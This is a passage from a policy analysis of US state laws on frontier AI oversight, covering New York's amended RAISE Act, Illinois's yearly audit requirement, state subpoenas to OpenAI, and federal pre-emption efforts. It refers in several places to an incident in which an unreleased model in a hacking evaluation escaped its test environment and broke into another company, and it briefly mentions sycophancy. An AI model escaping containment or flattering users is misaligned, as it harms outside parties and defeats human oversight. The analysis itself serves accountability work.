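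State officials had no express right to collect these records. The Attorney General and the state's homeland security division could, on request, see the developer's "safety and security protocol", a forerunner of the frontier framework, with redactions only where federal law required them. The protocol had to describe the testing procedure in detail, including how the developer would check whether more computing power or other software could make the model more dangerous. Officials could have learned whether Merrow planned to test its model with ten attempts and a search engine, but not how the model scored. The Attorney General would have needed a subpoena to get the scores, and the duty to keep records would have made it more likely that the developer had them.

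The original Act also counted a company's own use of a model as deployment, except for work such as developing that model or evaluating models. The duty would therefore have covered Merrow-4 if Merrow's engineers, who use it every day, used it for anything other than such work.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists a yearly independent audit among the developer's duties, but the original text Hochul signed does not require one. The law firm may have relied on an earlier version of the bill.

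### What became of each clause

State Senator Andrew Gounardes, a sponsor of the original, introduced the amendment on 8 January 2026. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed and replaced the whole article.

| Subject | Signed in December 2025 | Effective January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Records of tests | Detailed enough for others to repeat the procedure | No duty |
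| What developers must keep | Test records and the unredacted protocol, for the model's deployment plus five years | Text redacted from published documents, for five years |
| State access on request | The protocol, almost unredacted | No right |
| Published test results | No duty | Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results |
| Internal use of a model | Counts as deployment | Summary of any risk assessment, sent to the new office |
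| Release despite an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | No ban, but developers must follow their own framework |
| False statements | Banned in or about required documents, if made knowingly | Banned on catastrophic risk generally, unless reasonable and in good faith |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court orders to stop a violation | Attorney General may seek them | No provision |

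The five-year rule in the amended Act is the same narrow rule on redactions as California's, not a remnant of the old duty, and it would not stop Merrow from deleting the model's 200 answers.

The amendment improved the law in two ways. The public now gets at least a summary of the results, which the original law did not require. The ban on false statements also now clearly covers an announcement such as "Merrow-3 remains below our risk threshold", even if it is unrelated to a required document.

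The amendment also changed which companies have the heaviest duties. The original applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. The amended Act uses California's test of $500 million in yearly revenue. A start-up that had spent $300 million on training but sold nothing would have had to keep test records under the original. Now it must publish basic facts about its models, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements, but it would not face the Attorney General's fines, which apply only to large frontier developers.

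BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* dates Hochul's signature on the amendment to 27 March. The original was due to take effect on 19 March, ninety days after she signed it, so the duty to keep test records may technically have been in force for eight days.

### What the new office receives

The amended Act creates the Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Hochul announced that DIGIT would oversee the state's AI and digital technology laws generally, according to the National Law Review.

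Every three months, a large developer must send DIGIT a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The developer can request a different schedule, but DIGIT has to agree, whereas California lets the developer choose. The statute requires only summaries, although Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, wrote that developers would file quarterly "assessments". It doesn't specify how long or detailed the summaries must be, so Merrow could probably satisfy it with a page on Merrow-4 that gave the conclusion and a few scores.

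All frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The two states define these incidents in mostly the same way.

Large developers must file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew it at least every two years. The statement lists the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three contact people. Developers also fund DIGIT through "pro rata shares" that the department sets, though the Act doesn't specify whether the shares depend on revenue or something else. After a hearing, DIGIT can fine a company $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, for failing to file a statement or correct false information in it. If a company doesn't pay its share, DIGIT can impose a penalty equal to the amount owed.

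Only the Attorney General can sue for the larger fines. The maximum for five separate false statements would be $13 million ($1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other four), compared with $130 million under the original Act and $5 million in California.

The amended RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, gives DIGIT no power to examine test records, demand other documents, inspect offices, question staff or run a model. One of the developer's three contacts is responsible for "receiving inquiries" from the office, but the Act sets no deadline for a reply and no penalty for refusing one. If DIGIT doubted Merrow's 48% and asked for the 200 answers, Merrow could refuse. The Department of Financial Services has stronger powers over banks and insurers under other statutes, but the RAISE Act does not extend those powers to AI developers.

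DIGIT can share incident reports and internal-use summaries with other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the Attorney General, who can subpoena the records behind them. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange these reports securely through a platform that financial regulators already use. This could expose a developer that gave two states different accounts of the same risk, but it would not reveal the error if Merrow sent both states the same wrong score.

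The reports are exempt from New York's public records law. The clause exempting the internal-use summaries cites the wrong section of the Act, which may give a journalist grounds to challenge that exemption. From 2028, DIGIT must send the governor and leading legislators a yearly report with any changes it recommends to the Act and anonymized information about incidents.

### Whether DIGIT's rules could restore the duty

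DIGIT may adopt rules to implement the Act and may "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. The Act's examples include reporting information about the aftermath of an incident and sending frontier frameworks to the office. This provision would have almost no effect if it let DIGIT consider new requirements but not impose them, though a developer could argue for that reading.

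How far DIGIT could go depends on what it asked for:

- **More detail in summaries.** DIGIT could probably require Merrow to report the number of attempts, the marking method and the score of every run. This is an additional reporting requirement in the ordinary sense.
- **Complete test records.** A rule that made Merrow send DIGIT the questions, settings and answers would also be a reporting requirement. Merrow would argue that the legislature chose summaries, and that DIGIT was replacing them with something much more intrusive.
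- **Keeping records at the company.** This is neither reporting nor publication, so DIGIT would have to rely on its general power to implement the Act. It could argue that nobody can check a summary after the developer deletes the evidence.
- **Inspecting records or testing models.** A rule on this would be the hardest to defend, because the Act contains no inspection power for it to implement.

Merrow's lawyers would have a good argument against a rule requiring it to keep test records, because the legislature had enacted that duty and then repealed it. In a similar case in 1987, New York's highest court struck down an agency's restrictions on indoor smoking, partly because legislators had repeatedly failed to agree on the subject.

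Even a valid rule on keeping records might be difficult to enforce. The Attorney General can seek fines when a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a banned false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework, but not when it loses a test record. DIGIT would do better to require developers, when they release a model, to send it a description of each important test that is detailed enough for others to replicate the test. The Attorney General could then seek a fine if the document was missing or incomplete, and Merrow could not delete the copy in DIGIT's files. A developer could also promise in its framework to keep its test records, and the state could fine it for breaking the promise.

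### Why Hochul wanted the change

Hochul made the amendments a condition of approving the original bill, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. Her main public reason was consistency with California. In a statement quoted by CDO Magazine, she said the law would create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while the federal government failed to act.

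Ha (2025), in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*, reported that Hochul proposed scaling back the RAISE Act after lobbying by technology companies. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents the city's technology industry, thanked her and called alignment with California a step towards "reducing patchwork policy".

Companies save work if one set of documents satisfies two states. Similar state laws may also be easier to defend politically. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump announced a task force to challenge state AI laws, and a White House official later complained to Spangler about "a patchwork of conflicting state laws". But Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warned that even the amended Act could conflict with federal efforts to limit state regulation.

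Consistency with California did not require New York to drop the test records. The amended Act still has its own incident deadline, registration system, levy and higher fines for repeat violations, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes parts of it as "a marked departure" from California's law. A company that can meet a separate 72-hour deadline for New York can also keep its test files. Two other objections to the duty were stronger. A developer might not know how much detail was "sufficient" and could have faced a $10 million fine for guessing wrong, and a collection of weapons questions and answers would be a target for theft. Lawmakers could have addressed both concerns with a clearer standard and rules on secure storage.

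### First appointments and the RAISE Act 2.0

In September 2026 Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) names Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in James's office, as the unit's incoming leader. The article describes DIGIT's work on registration, incident reports and the levy, but mentions no rule about test records.

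New York is also setting up a research centre at Binghamton University that will test AI systems independently, according to Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report. The RAISE Act gives the centre no right to a developer's models or test files. The centre could still test models on sale, or others with the developer's consent.

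At the end of October, Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a much stronger bill, the RAISE Act 2.0, which would require independent, state-licensed examiners to evaluate developers' safety practices and risk assessments. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that the bill would cover frontier developers that had spent more than $1 billion on their models over three years, even if they had not released a product. DIGIT could limit the computing power these developers use for training, and the Attorney General could ask a court to halt dangerous activities.

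Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that regulators and the public learn much of what they know about AI risks from companies' voluntary disclosures or from employees who sometimes sacrifice their careers to speak up. He wants examiners with the same technical background as the companies' researchers, so that companies cannot run "circles around them". He also said that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face hack had limited access to company information and only a few days for their review.

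Licensed examiners would address the lack of access more directly than any rule DIGIT could make under the current Act. But they could examine Merrow's old tests only if Merrow still had the records, so the record-keeping duty that New York repealed would help them.

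## Illinois's yearly independent audit

Illinois has already made outside audits compulsory, while New York's licensed examiners exist only in a bill. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. Its rules on frameworks, published summaries and incident reports mostly follow those of California and New York. Its main addition is the yearly audit, which DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) calls the first such requirement in any US state. The auditor mainly checks whether a developer followed its own framework, so a developer can pass the audit even if its tests are poor.

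### Who needs an auditor, and who can be one

A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Whether it qualifies depends on its revenue in the previous calendar year, including that of affiliates, so a developer whose revenue first passed $500 million in 2028 would qualify on 1 January 2029 and need an auditor from 1 April. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until 2029.

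The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit but may not make the payment or its size depend on the result.

Lawmakers added most of these rules late. The first version of the clause, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) of 11 May, called the audit independent but set no conditions on auditors' finances, pay or competence. Schweikert (2026), in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, reported that John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader, told a committee he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. A second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), of 19 May, contained the present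 rules and moved the first audits from 2027 to 2028. Schweikert reported that the changes drew on requests from the state's emergency management agency, Senate Republicans, Anthropic and Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation.

If a developer doesn't have the audit done, the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The Act has no penalty for auditors, though an auditor that signed off on a bad report would risk its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit under other laws.

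### What the auditor has to check

The audit covers "the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10 of the Act. Section 10 contains the duties to publish a framework and follow it, to publish transparency reports and to send the state summaries of risks from internal use. The auditor does not have to check compliance with the incident-reporting deadlines or the whistleblower protections, which are in other sections. Lawyers have described the audit more broadly, as covering compliance with the whole Act (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026; Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

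Section 10 sets no minimum standard for the framework. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) calls the audit "relatively modest" because it does not evaluate a model's capability or the adequacy of its safeguards. Scott Wisor, Secure AI's policy director, who helped shape the bill, acknowledged the same limit in an interview for Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). He said that a company could do everything it promised in its framework, have an evaluator confirm it, and still release something risky.

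Section 10 also includes the same ban on misleading statements as California's law, giving the auditor a reason to look beyond the framework. If Merrow announces that a model is below its risk threshold, an auditor could compare that claim with the logs. Because of the good-faith exception, the auditor would also have to find out what Merrow's staff knew. An auditor who only checked whether Merrow had kept its promises might never open the logs, and the Act gives little guidance on how far an audit should go.

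The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" and explain any material deviations. The May draft would have required the report to cover any noncompliance the auditor identified. Under the final wording, an auditor could leave out the fact that Merrow published a document a day late. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, meaning its arrangements for making sure staff follow the rules, and whether the senior people in charge have enough authority. The report must list the audit staff and any conflicts of interest, and describe the method and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed.

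### Access to materials, but not to the model

The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the Act. For a virology test, that should cover the logs, settings and internal memos, if they still exist. The Act requires Merrow to keep audit reports and redacted text, but not the model's answers. Merrow can make the auditor work at its offices and restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions make sense for weapons questions, but they could leave the auditor with little evidence to defend a finding that Merrow later disputes.

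The clause does not expressly give the auditor a right to use the model, rerun a test or interview staff. An auditor could argue that a model counts as "materials", but the restrictions on copying and removing materials suggest that lawmakers had documents in mind. The argument would be stronger if a framework made a promise about how the model behaves. If Merrow had promised a filter to block requests for help with dangerous viruses, for example, its design documents would not prove that the filter worked. The auditor might need to send it some requests, which it could do as an ordinary customer.

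The auditor has no right to interview staff, which is odd because an auditor can hardly judge from an organization chart whether a safety officer has real authority. Most developers would probably allow interviews, since a refusal would look bad in the audit report's section on method.

### What the Attorney General receives

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It sends the same redacted copy to the Attorney General and the emergency management agency. It may black out text for the same reasons as in California, such as to protect trade secrets or public safety.

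The Attorney General has no right under the Act to see more than the public does. The draft of 11 May would have given both state bodies, on request, a copy of the report with redactions only where federal law required them. An amendment eight days later removed this, and DLA Piper found no provision giving any state body an explicit right to the full report.

Suppose Merrow cited public safety to black out a page about its virology test. The Attorney General could not tell from the report whether that page described a dangerous experiment or a test that Merrow had skipped. Merrow must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward, so it could be subpoenaed. Lawmakers seem to have expected the state might obtain such material, because the Act exempts full reports and auditors' working papers from the state's public records law if officials obtain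 them.

A developer has to publish at least a redacted version of the report. If that version describes a broken promise, the Attorney General can use it as evidence to seek a fine against the developer for breaking its own framework.

### A clean report on a flawed test

Suppose Merrow promises in its framework for 2028 to run its virology test on every new frontier model before release, have a safety committee review the result, and add safeguards if the score reaches 65%. In March it releases Merrow-5, which answered 104 of the test's 200 questions correctly, a score of 52%.

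The auditor visits in September. She checks that the test finished before the release date and that the version in the logs is the one on sale. She counts 104 correct marks, reads the committee's minutes and finds the same score in the published summary. Everything matches, so she reports that Merrow substantially complied.

She would have caught some errors, but others could survive:

| Error at Merrow | What the framework promises | Likely result of the audit |
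|---|---|---|
| Test finished a week after release | A test before release | Material deviation |
| Engineers tested an older version | A test of each new model | Material deviation |
| Committee never saw the score | A review of the result | Material deviation |
| Marking program failed 30 correct answers | Nothing about marking | Clean, unless someone re-marks the answers |
| Model got one attempt and no web search | Nothing about effort | Clean |
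| Questions rewarded textbook recall | Nothing about test design | Clean |
| 65% was too high a threshold | A threshold of 65% | Clean |

The marking error would matter most here, because with those 30 answers counted, Merrow-5 would have scored 134, or 67%, and Merrow would have owed the public extra safeguards. The auditor would need a biologist to find the error. The Act requires access to expertise in the safety of frontier models but not in virology, so a qualified auditor might have nobody who could re-mark the answers.

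A vaguer framework would have made the audit easier to pass. If Merrow had promised only to "assess biological risks as appropriate", the auditor could hardly have called even the late test a deviation. The NYU center warns that nobody can meaningfully audit promises such as "we may also solicit external expert input". Developers have a reason to promise less, because they can be fined for breaking a specific commitment but not for omitting one.

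Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the first required one. Merrow would not have to publish the trial's results and could use them to fix its procedures. It could also use them to find promises it was not keeping and delete those promises before the framework became binding in Illinois.

### Who supported the bill, and who opposed it

OpenAI and Anthropic testified for the bill, which passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House unanimously. Cesar Fernandez, who handles state government relations at Anthropic, told WIRED (*Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*) that the bill would help set a baseline for every leading developer. Companies that already publish frameworks also lose less from such a law than rivals that don't.

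In April, OpenAI had backed a different Illinois bill, SB 3444. Fortune (2026) reported that the bill would have shielded frontier developers from liability for mass casualties or more than $1 billion in property damage, and that Anthropic opposed it. SB 315 contains no such shield, but it also does not let victims sue for violations. That same month, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told a Senate committee that the federal government was well placed to lead on safety, but that Illinois, California and New York could set a national direction with matching rules. SB 315's audit requirement makes the three states' rules less uniform.

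Trade groups focused on the lack of standards. NetChoice (2026) argued that companies would have to hire "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits against non-existent standards". CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) asked Pritzker to first study whether credible auditors existed, as Virginia had decided to do. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress, whose partners include Google and Amazon, told WIRED that the regime was "all liability and no standards".

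The NYU center replied that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that checking a company against its own framework does not require agreement on what makes a model safe. This is a good answer for the simpler checks, such as comparing a test date with a release date, which need no new standard. But an auditor also has to decide how many of a developer's tests to examine and which deviations are material, and two competent auditors could reach different conclusions about the same company. The center suggests that the emergency management agency publish non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves.

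NetChoice's complaint about liability is weaker. It cited fines of up to $3 million, but the maximum for a first violation is $1 million, and the amount depends on severity. A court would be unlikely to impose the maximum on a company that had honestly tried to find an auditor. NetChoice also objected to rules on "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and child safety that are not in the enacted law.

The Consumer Technology Association (2026) made a better point when it complained that liability was unclear for models that other companies modify. The 19 May amendment stated that the original developer did not count as the frontier developer of a version that an unaffiliated person had modified, but the enacted definition omits that sentence.

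Jeremy Kudon, who leads a coalition of AI start-ups, called the audits an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers. But a company with revenue below $500 million does not need an audit unless its affiliates' revenue takes it over the limit.

The shortage of auditors is a more serious problem. Latham & Watkins expects financial auditors to lack knowledge of AI safety, and safety researchers to lack audit experience or sufficient independence. It suggests that cybersecurity audit firms might acquire the expertise by 2028. WIRED named the Big Four accounting firms and research groups such as METR and Transluce as possible auditors. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that the bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, expected both boutique and large accounting firms to do the work. Few companies are large enough to need an audit,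 so a handful of good teams might be enough at first.

The audit rule may also attract a federal challenge. Wilson Sonsini (2026) judged in July that the rule could leave Illinois more exposed to one than California or New York, given the Trump administration's preference for voluntary measures. The state can designate a federal standard for developers to follow instead of the Act, but that standard would have to require equivalent audits.

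### When the audited company pays

The developer chooses its auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to rehire the firm the next year. The ban on payment by results stops Merrow from offering a bonus for a clean report, but the auditor may still worry about losing the next contract if its report is harsh.

The auditor's other work for Merrow could create a larger conflict. An accounting firm might earn $1 million from the audit and $20 million from advising Merrow on tax and software. The Act does not define "financial interest", and a court might read it as covering shares and loans but not consulting fees. The auditor must disclose its staff's conflicts of interest, but Merrow does not have to change auditors after a few years and may hire the lead auditor after the audit. The European Commission, by contrast, appoints the experts who test models for it.

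Evidence from another industry suggests that this matters. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors whom factories chose and paid tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of who pays. Emissions readings are also easier to recheck than a judgement that Merrow "substantially complied".

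Illinois could borrow parts of this design. The state already charges large developers fees to pay for administering the Act, and lawmakers could have it collect audit fees and assign auditors too. Other proposals rely on licensing. Under a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, the government would license and oversee the organizations that audit large developers, according to DLA Piper. A lenient auditor could lose its license, but developers would still hire their own auditors and could pick the most lenient licensed firm.

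## Subpoenas from state attorneys general

Most states have no law on frontier models, so developers don't have to send those states frameworks, summaries or audit reports. But every state has a law against deceiving consumers, and these laws generally let the attorney general demand documents before filing a lawsuit. In August 2026 Alabama used its law to ask OpenAI for records of the tests that led to the Hugging Face hack.

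### Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI

The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007*, dated 20 August, gave OpenAI until 14 September (25 days) to answer 16 requests. A subpoena duces tecum is an order to produce documents. This subpoena's legal basis is the Alabama Code's *Section 8-19-9* (2006), part of the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. The section lets the attorney general subpoena "any person" for papers, documents and physical evidence relevant to a possible violation, without a judge's prior approval. It sets no minimum for the company's revenue, the model's size or the harm the model might cause.

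The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced that it was investigating whether OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness" to ensure the safety of its products had violated consumer law. A violation could be hard to prove, because consumer law mainly covers how companies treat their customers, and the hack began in an internal test. Alabama would probably have to identify something misleading that OpenAI had told the public about its safety practices, as California alleges in its lawsuit. But the state can investigate a possible violation before it has the evidence to prove it.

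About half of the requests concern testing:

| Request | What OpenAI must supply |
|---|---|
| 2 | All documents on the July intrusion and the tests that led to it |
| 5 and 6 | A detailed description of the safety measures during those tests, with the documents behind it |
| 7 | All materials on the unreleased model involved |
| 8 and 9 | The name of everyone at OpenAI who raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing, with the related documents |
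| 14 | All materials on policies and oversight for safe evaluations, including concerns that these were lacking |
| 16 | All materials on any past or current test that prompts models to attempt advanced hacking |

Request 7 could produce more than its drafters intended. If OpenAI had also tested the unreleased model's knowledge of biology, those results would also be "materials" on the model. An exemption for research before release might limit the European Commission's questions about the same incident, but the section of Alabama law behind the subpoena has no such exemption. Request 8 would give Alabama a list of potential witnesses, some of whom may not want their employer to name them to a state investigator.

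The instructions also make it harder for a company to leave out an embarrassing result. OpenAI must supply drafts and earlier versions of each document. If a document no longer exists, the company must describe it and state who destroyed it, when, how and why. It must list anything it withholds as legally privileged. An employee must swear that the search was thorough and that the answers are complete and not misleading.

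Suppose Alabama sent Merrow a similar subpoena for all documents on its virology test. Merrow would have to include documents on the run in which an earlier version of Merrow-3 scored 66%, even if the state didn't know about that run.

Alabama demanded documents and written answers but did not ask to use the model. A lawyer could argue that "all materials" on a model includes its weights, but the delivery instructions cover numbered pages, emails, spreadsheets and databases. If the state sued, it could seek more through discovery.

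Alabama's attorney general wants to know why a test environment failed to contain a model, and may receive evaluation results, but only because they are in the same files. None of the requests is about whether OpenAI's scores were accurate. An attorney general who doubted a score would need to write different requests and have a reason to think the score had misled consumers.

### What happens if the company doesn't comply

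On 16 September, two days after the deadline, Alabama's chief counsel, Katherine Robertson, told CBS News that the state "certainly hadn't received everything that we sought". Knowles (2026), in *Katherine Robertson*, reported that the state had been in contact with OpenAI and would find out what went wrong before deciding on further legal action. By then, OpenAI had published its own findings about the incident. Companies and investigators often negotiate what to hand over and when, so the missing material is not strong evidence of obstruction.

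The subpoena has less immediate force than its language suggests. If a company disobeys without a lawful excuse, the attorney general has to ask a court to order it to comply. The Alabama Judicial System's rules define wilful disobedience of a court's order as contempt, so serious penalties for ignoring the subpoena would probably come only after a judge had ruled. An employee who knowingly signed a false affidavit for OpenAI could face criminal charges sooner, since lying under oath is a crime. Unlike the attorney general, the European Commission can itself fine a model provider for an incomplete answer.

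OpenAI could argue in court that requests for "all materials" on every hacking test are too broad, that its internal tests were not consumer transactions, or that its lawyers' review of the hack is privileged. It could also dispute whether an Alabama court can enforce the demand against a California company, although OpenAI has customers in Alabama. Courts sometimes block such demands. In 2024 a federal judge stopped Texas's attorney general from enforcing one against Media Matters, a media watchdog, after finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's journalism. OpenAI would have difficulty arguing retaliation, because the demand concerns a hack it has admitted.

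Robertson called the tools of state attorneys general "a lot more agile" than policymaking in Congress. A state can start quickly, as Alabama did when it issued its subpoena 30 days after OpenAI disclosed the hack, but getting useful evidence may take much longer. Alabama also started only after OpenAI's models had broken into another company, and an attorney general who waits for such an incident will not find a flawed evaluation before release.

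The evidence may be hard to use. In its instructions, Alabama asks for most documents as page images at 300 dots per inch, a format that suits letters better than the logs of an AI agent that took thousands of actions. It also allows OpenAI to deliver databases in working form, with any keys needed to read them, and a state that wanted to analyse test results would do well to insist on that.

Without scientific help, lawyers could count the 96 correct marks in Merrow's files, find the 66% run, and read emails about why Merrow left that run out of the system card. But they would need experts to re-mark the answers or judge how hard Merrow had tried. A subpoena is therefore better for finding out what a company knew than what its model can do.

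### The coalition letter and the 42-state subpoena

Alabama joined 14 other states in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 17 days before it issued its subpoena. The states, led by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of material. Several concern evaluations, including past tests of advanced hacking, the rules for running tests safely, and staff recommendations for more safeguards. Alabama later demanded much of the same material in nearly the same words.

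The letter was not a subpoena, and OpenAI did not have to send any documents in reply. Its practical value was the warning that a court could penalize OpenAI for destroying evidence if the states sued. American courts generally expect a company to keep relevant records once it can foresee a lawsuit, and after this letter OpenAI would have difficulty arguing that it had not foreseen one. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois do not require developers to keep their raw test results. A letter like this can partly fill that gap, but only for files that still exist at the company that receives it.

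The attorneys general also asked OpenAI not to punish whistleblowers, and to stop all internal evaluations that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it can run them safely. Stopping would reduce the risk of another escape, but OpenAI and its regulators would know less about what new models can do. It might also conflict with OpenAI's duty to evaluate its models under the EU's AI Act. The attorneys general did not explain in their letter what evidence of safety would be enough for OpenAI to resume the tests.

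FOX Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* describes the signers as Republicans. A larger coalition had already begun a broader investigation. On 12 June, New York Attorney General Letitia James, a Democrat, served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 attorneys general. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) called it the broadest investigation any state government had launched against an AI company.

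That subpoena predates the hack and concerns OpenAI's treatment of its users. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe*, citing the Wall Street Journal, lists subjects including advertising, health data, children and elderly people, internal policies and "sycophancy" (a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users). Developers test for sycophancy, so the states may receive results from those tests, depending on how they worded the requests. OpenAI said it took the concerns seriously and intended to engage constructively.

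A joint investigation lets states share the work and gives a company more reason to cooperate, because it faces 42 potential plaintiffs instead of one. But a joint investigation can also take longer, because the states have to agree on what to ask for and which answers to accept.

### Test metrics in Texas and developer documents in Colorado

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, which took effect in January 2026, explicitly lets the state attorney general demand "any metrics the person uses to evaluate the performance" of an AI system. The attorney general may also ask for the system's known limitations, a high-level description of its safeguards, and other relevant documents reasonably necessary for the investigation.

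The word "metrics" is ambiguous. Merrow could answer that it measures the percentage of questions a model gets right, without giving a score. The attorney general could then ask for the scores and logs under his power to demand other documents, but he would have to explain why he needed them.

The Texas attorney general can use these powers only after someone submits a complaint through his website. A single complaint is enough, and he does not have to establish reasonable suspicion, according to Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation*. However, the complaint must allege a violation of the act, which mostly prohibits intentional misconduct, such as building a system to encourage suicide or crime or to discriminate unlawfully. A false claim that Merrow-3 is below its risk threshold would not obviously violate the act, so Texas would have to investigate it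 under its general consumer law.

The act also gives developers 60 days to fix a violation before the state can sue, and the attorney general cannot seek civil penalties over a system that nobody has deployed. A developer is not liable if it discovered the violation through its own testing. This gives companies a reason to keep good test records, which they might need as a defence.

Colorado has moved away from demanding test information. Its 2024 AI law covered systems that play a substantial part in decisions such as who gets a job or a loan. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), the law required developers to give businesses using these systems technical documentation on subjects including testing. The state replaced that law in May 2026. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* notes that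 the new law also drops a requirement to submit disclosures to the attorney general.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires developers, from January 2027, to describe a system's intended and harmful uses, the categories of its training data, its known limitations and how to use it properly. The list does not include test results, so a developer that knows about a limitation only because of a test could describe the limitation without providing the test.

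For at least three years, developers must keep records that demonstrate compliance, including version numbers and logs of changes. These details could help an investigator work out whether a company had tested the version it sold. Violations count as deceptive trade practices, so Colorado's attorney general can investigate them with the subpoena power in the state's consumer law. Lawmakers assumed this would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. The Texas attorney general's office expected to hire 12 people for that state's act, according to Texas Policy Research's *HB 149 Legislative Priority*.

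### Federal attempts to override state laws

The federal government could take some of these powers away through pre-emption, the rule that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. On 11 December 2025, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The same order withholds some federal broadband money from states whose AI rules are judged "onerous". An executive order cannot repeal a state law, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has argued. The task force has to persuade a court that a particular law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

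Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a second attempt to override state law, this one by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer law. In July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to override state law.

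Even so, a state may retreat before it loses in court. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that Elon Musk's company xAI sued to overturn Colorado's 2024 law and that the federal government joined the suit. Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. The governor signed the weaker replacement on 14 May, before any court had decided whether the original was valid. The risk of losing federal money can also make a state retreat. When Governor Greg Abbott signed the Texas Legislature's act in 2025, he wrote that he would instruct agencies to protect the state's federal funding if federal law came to prohibit state enforcement of AI rules.

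Congress has clearer authority to override state laws but had not done so by early December 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would have pre-empted state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026); GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026)). Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting.

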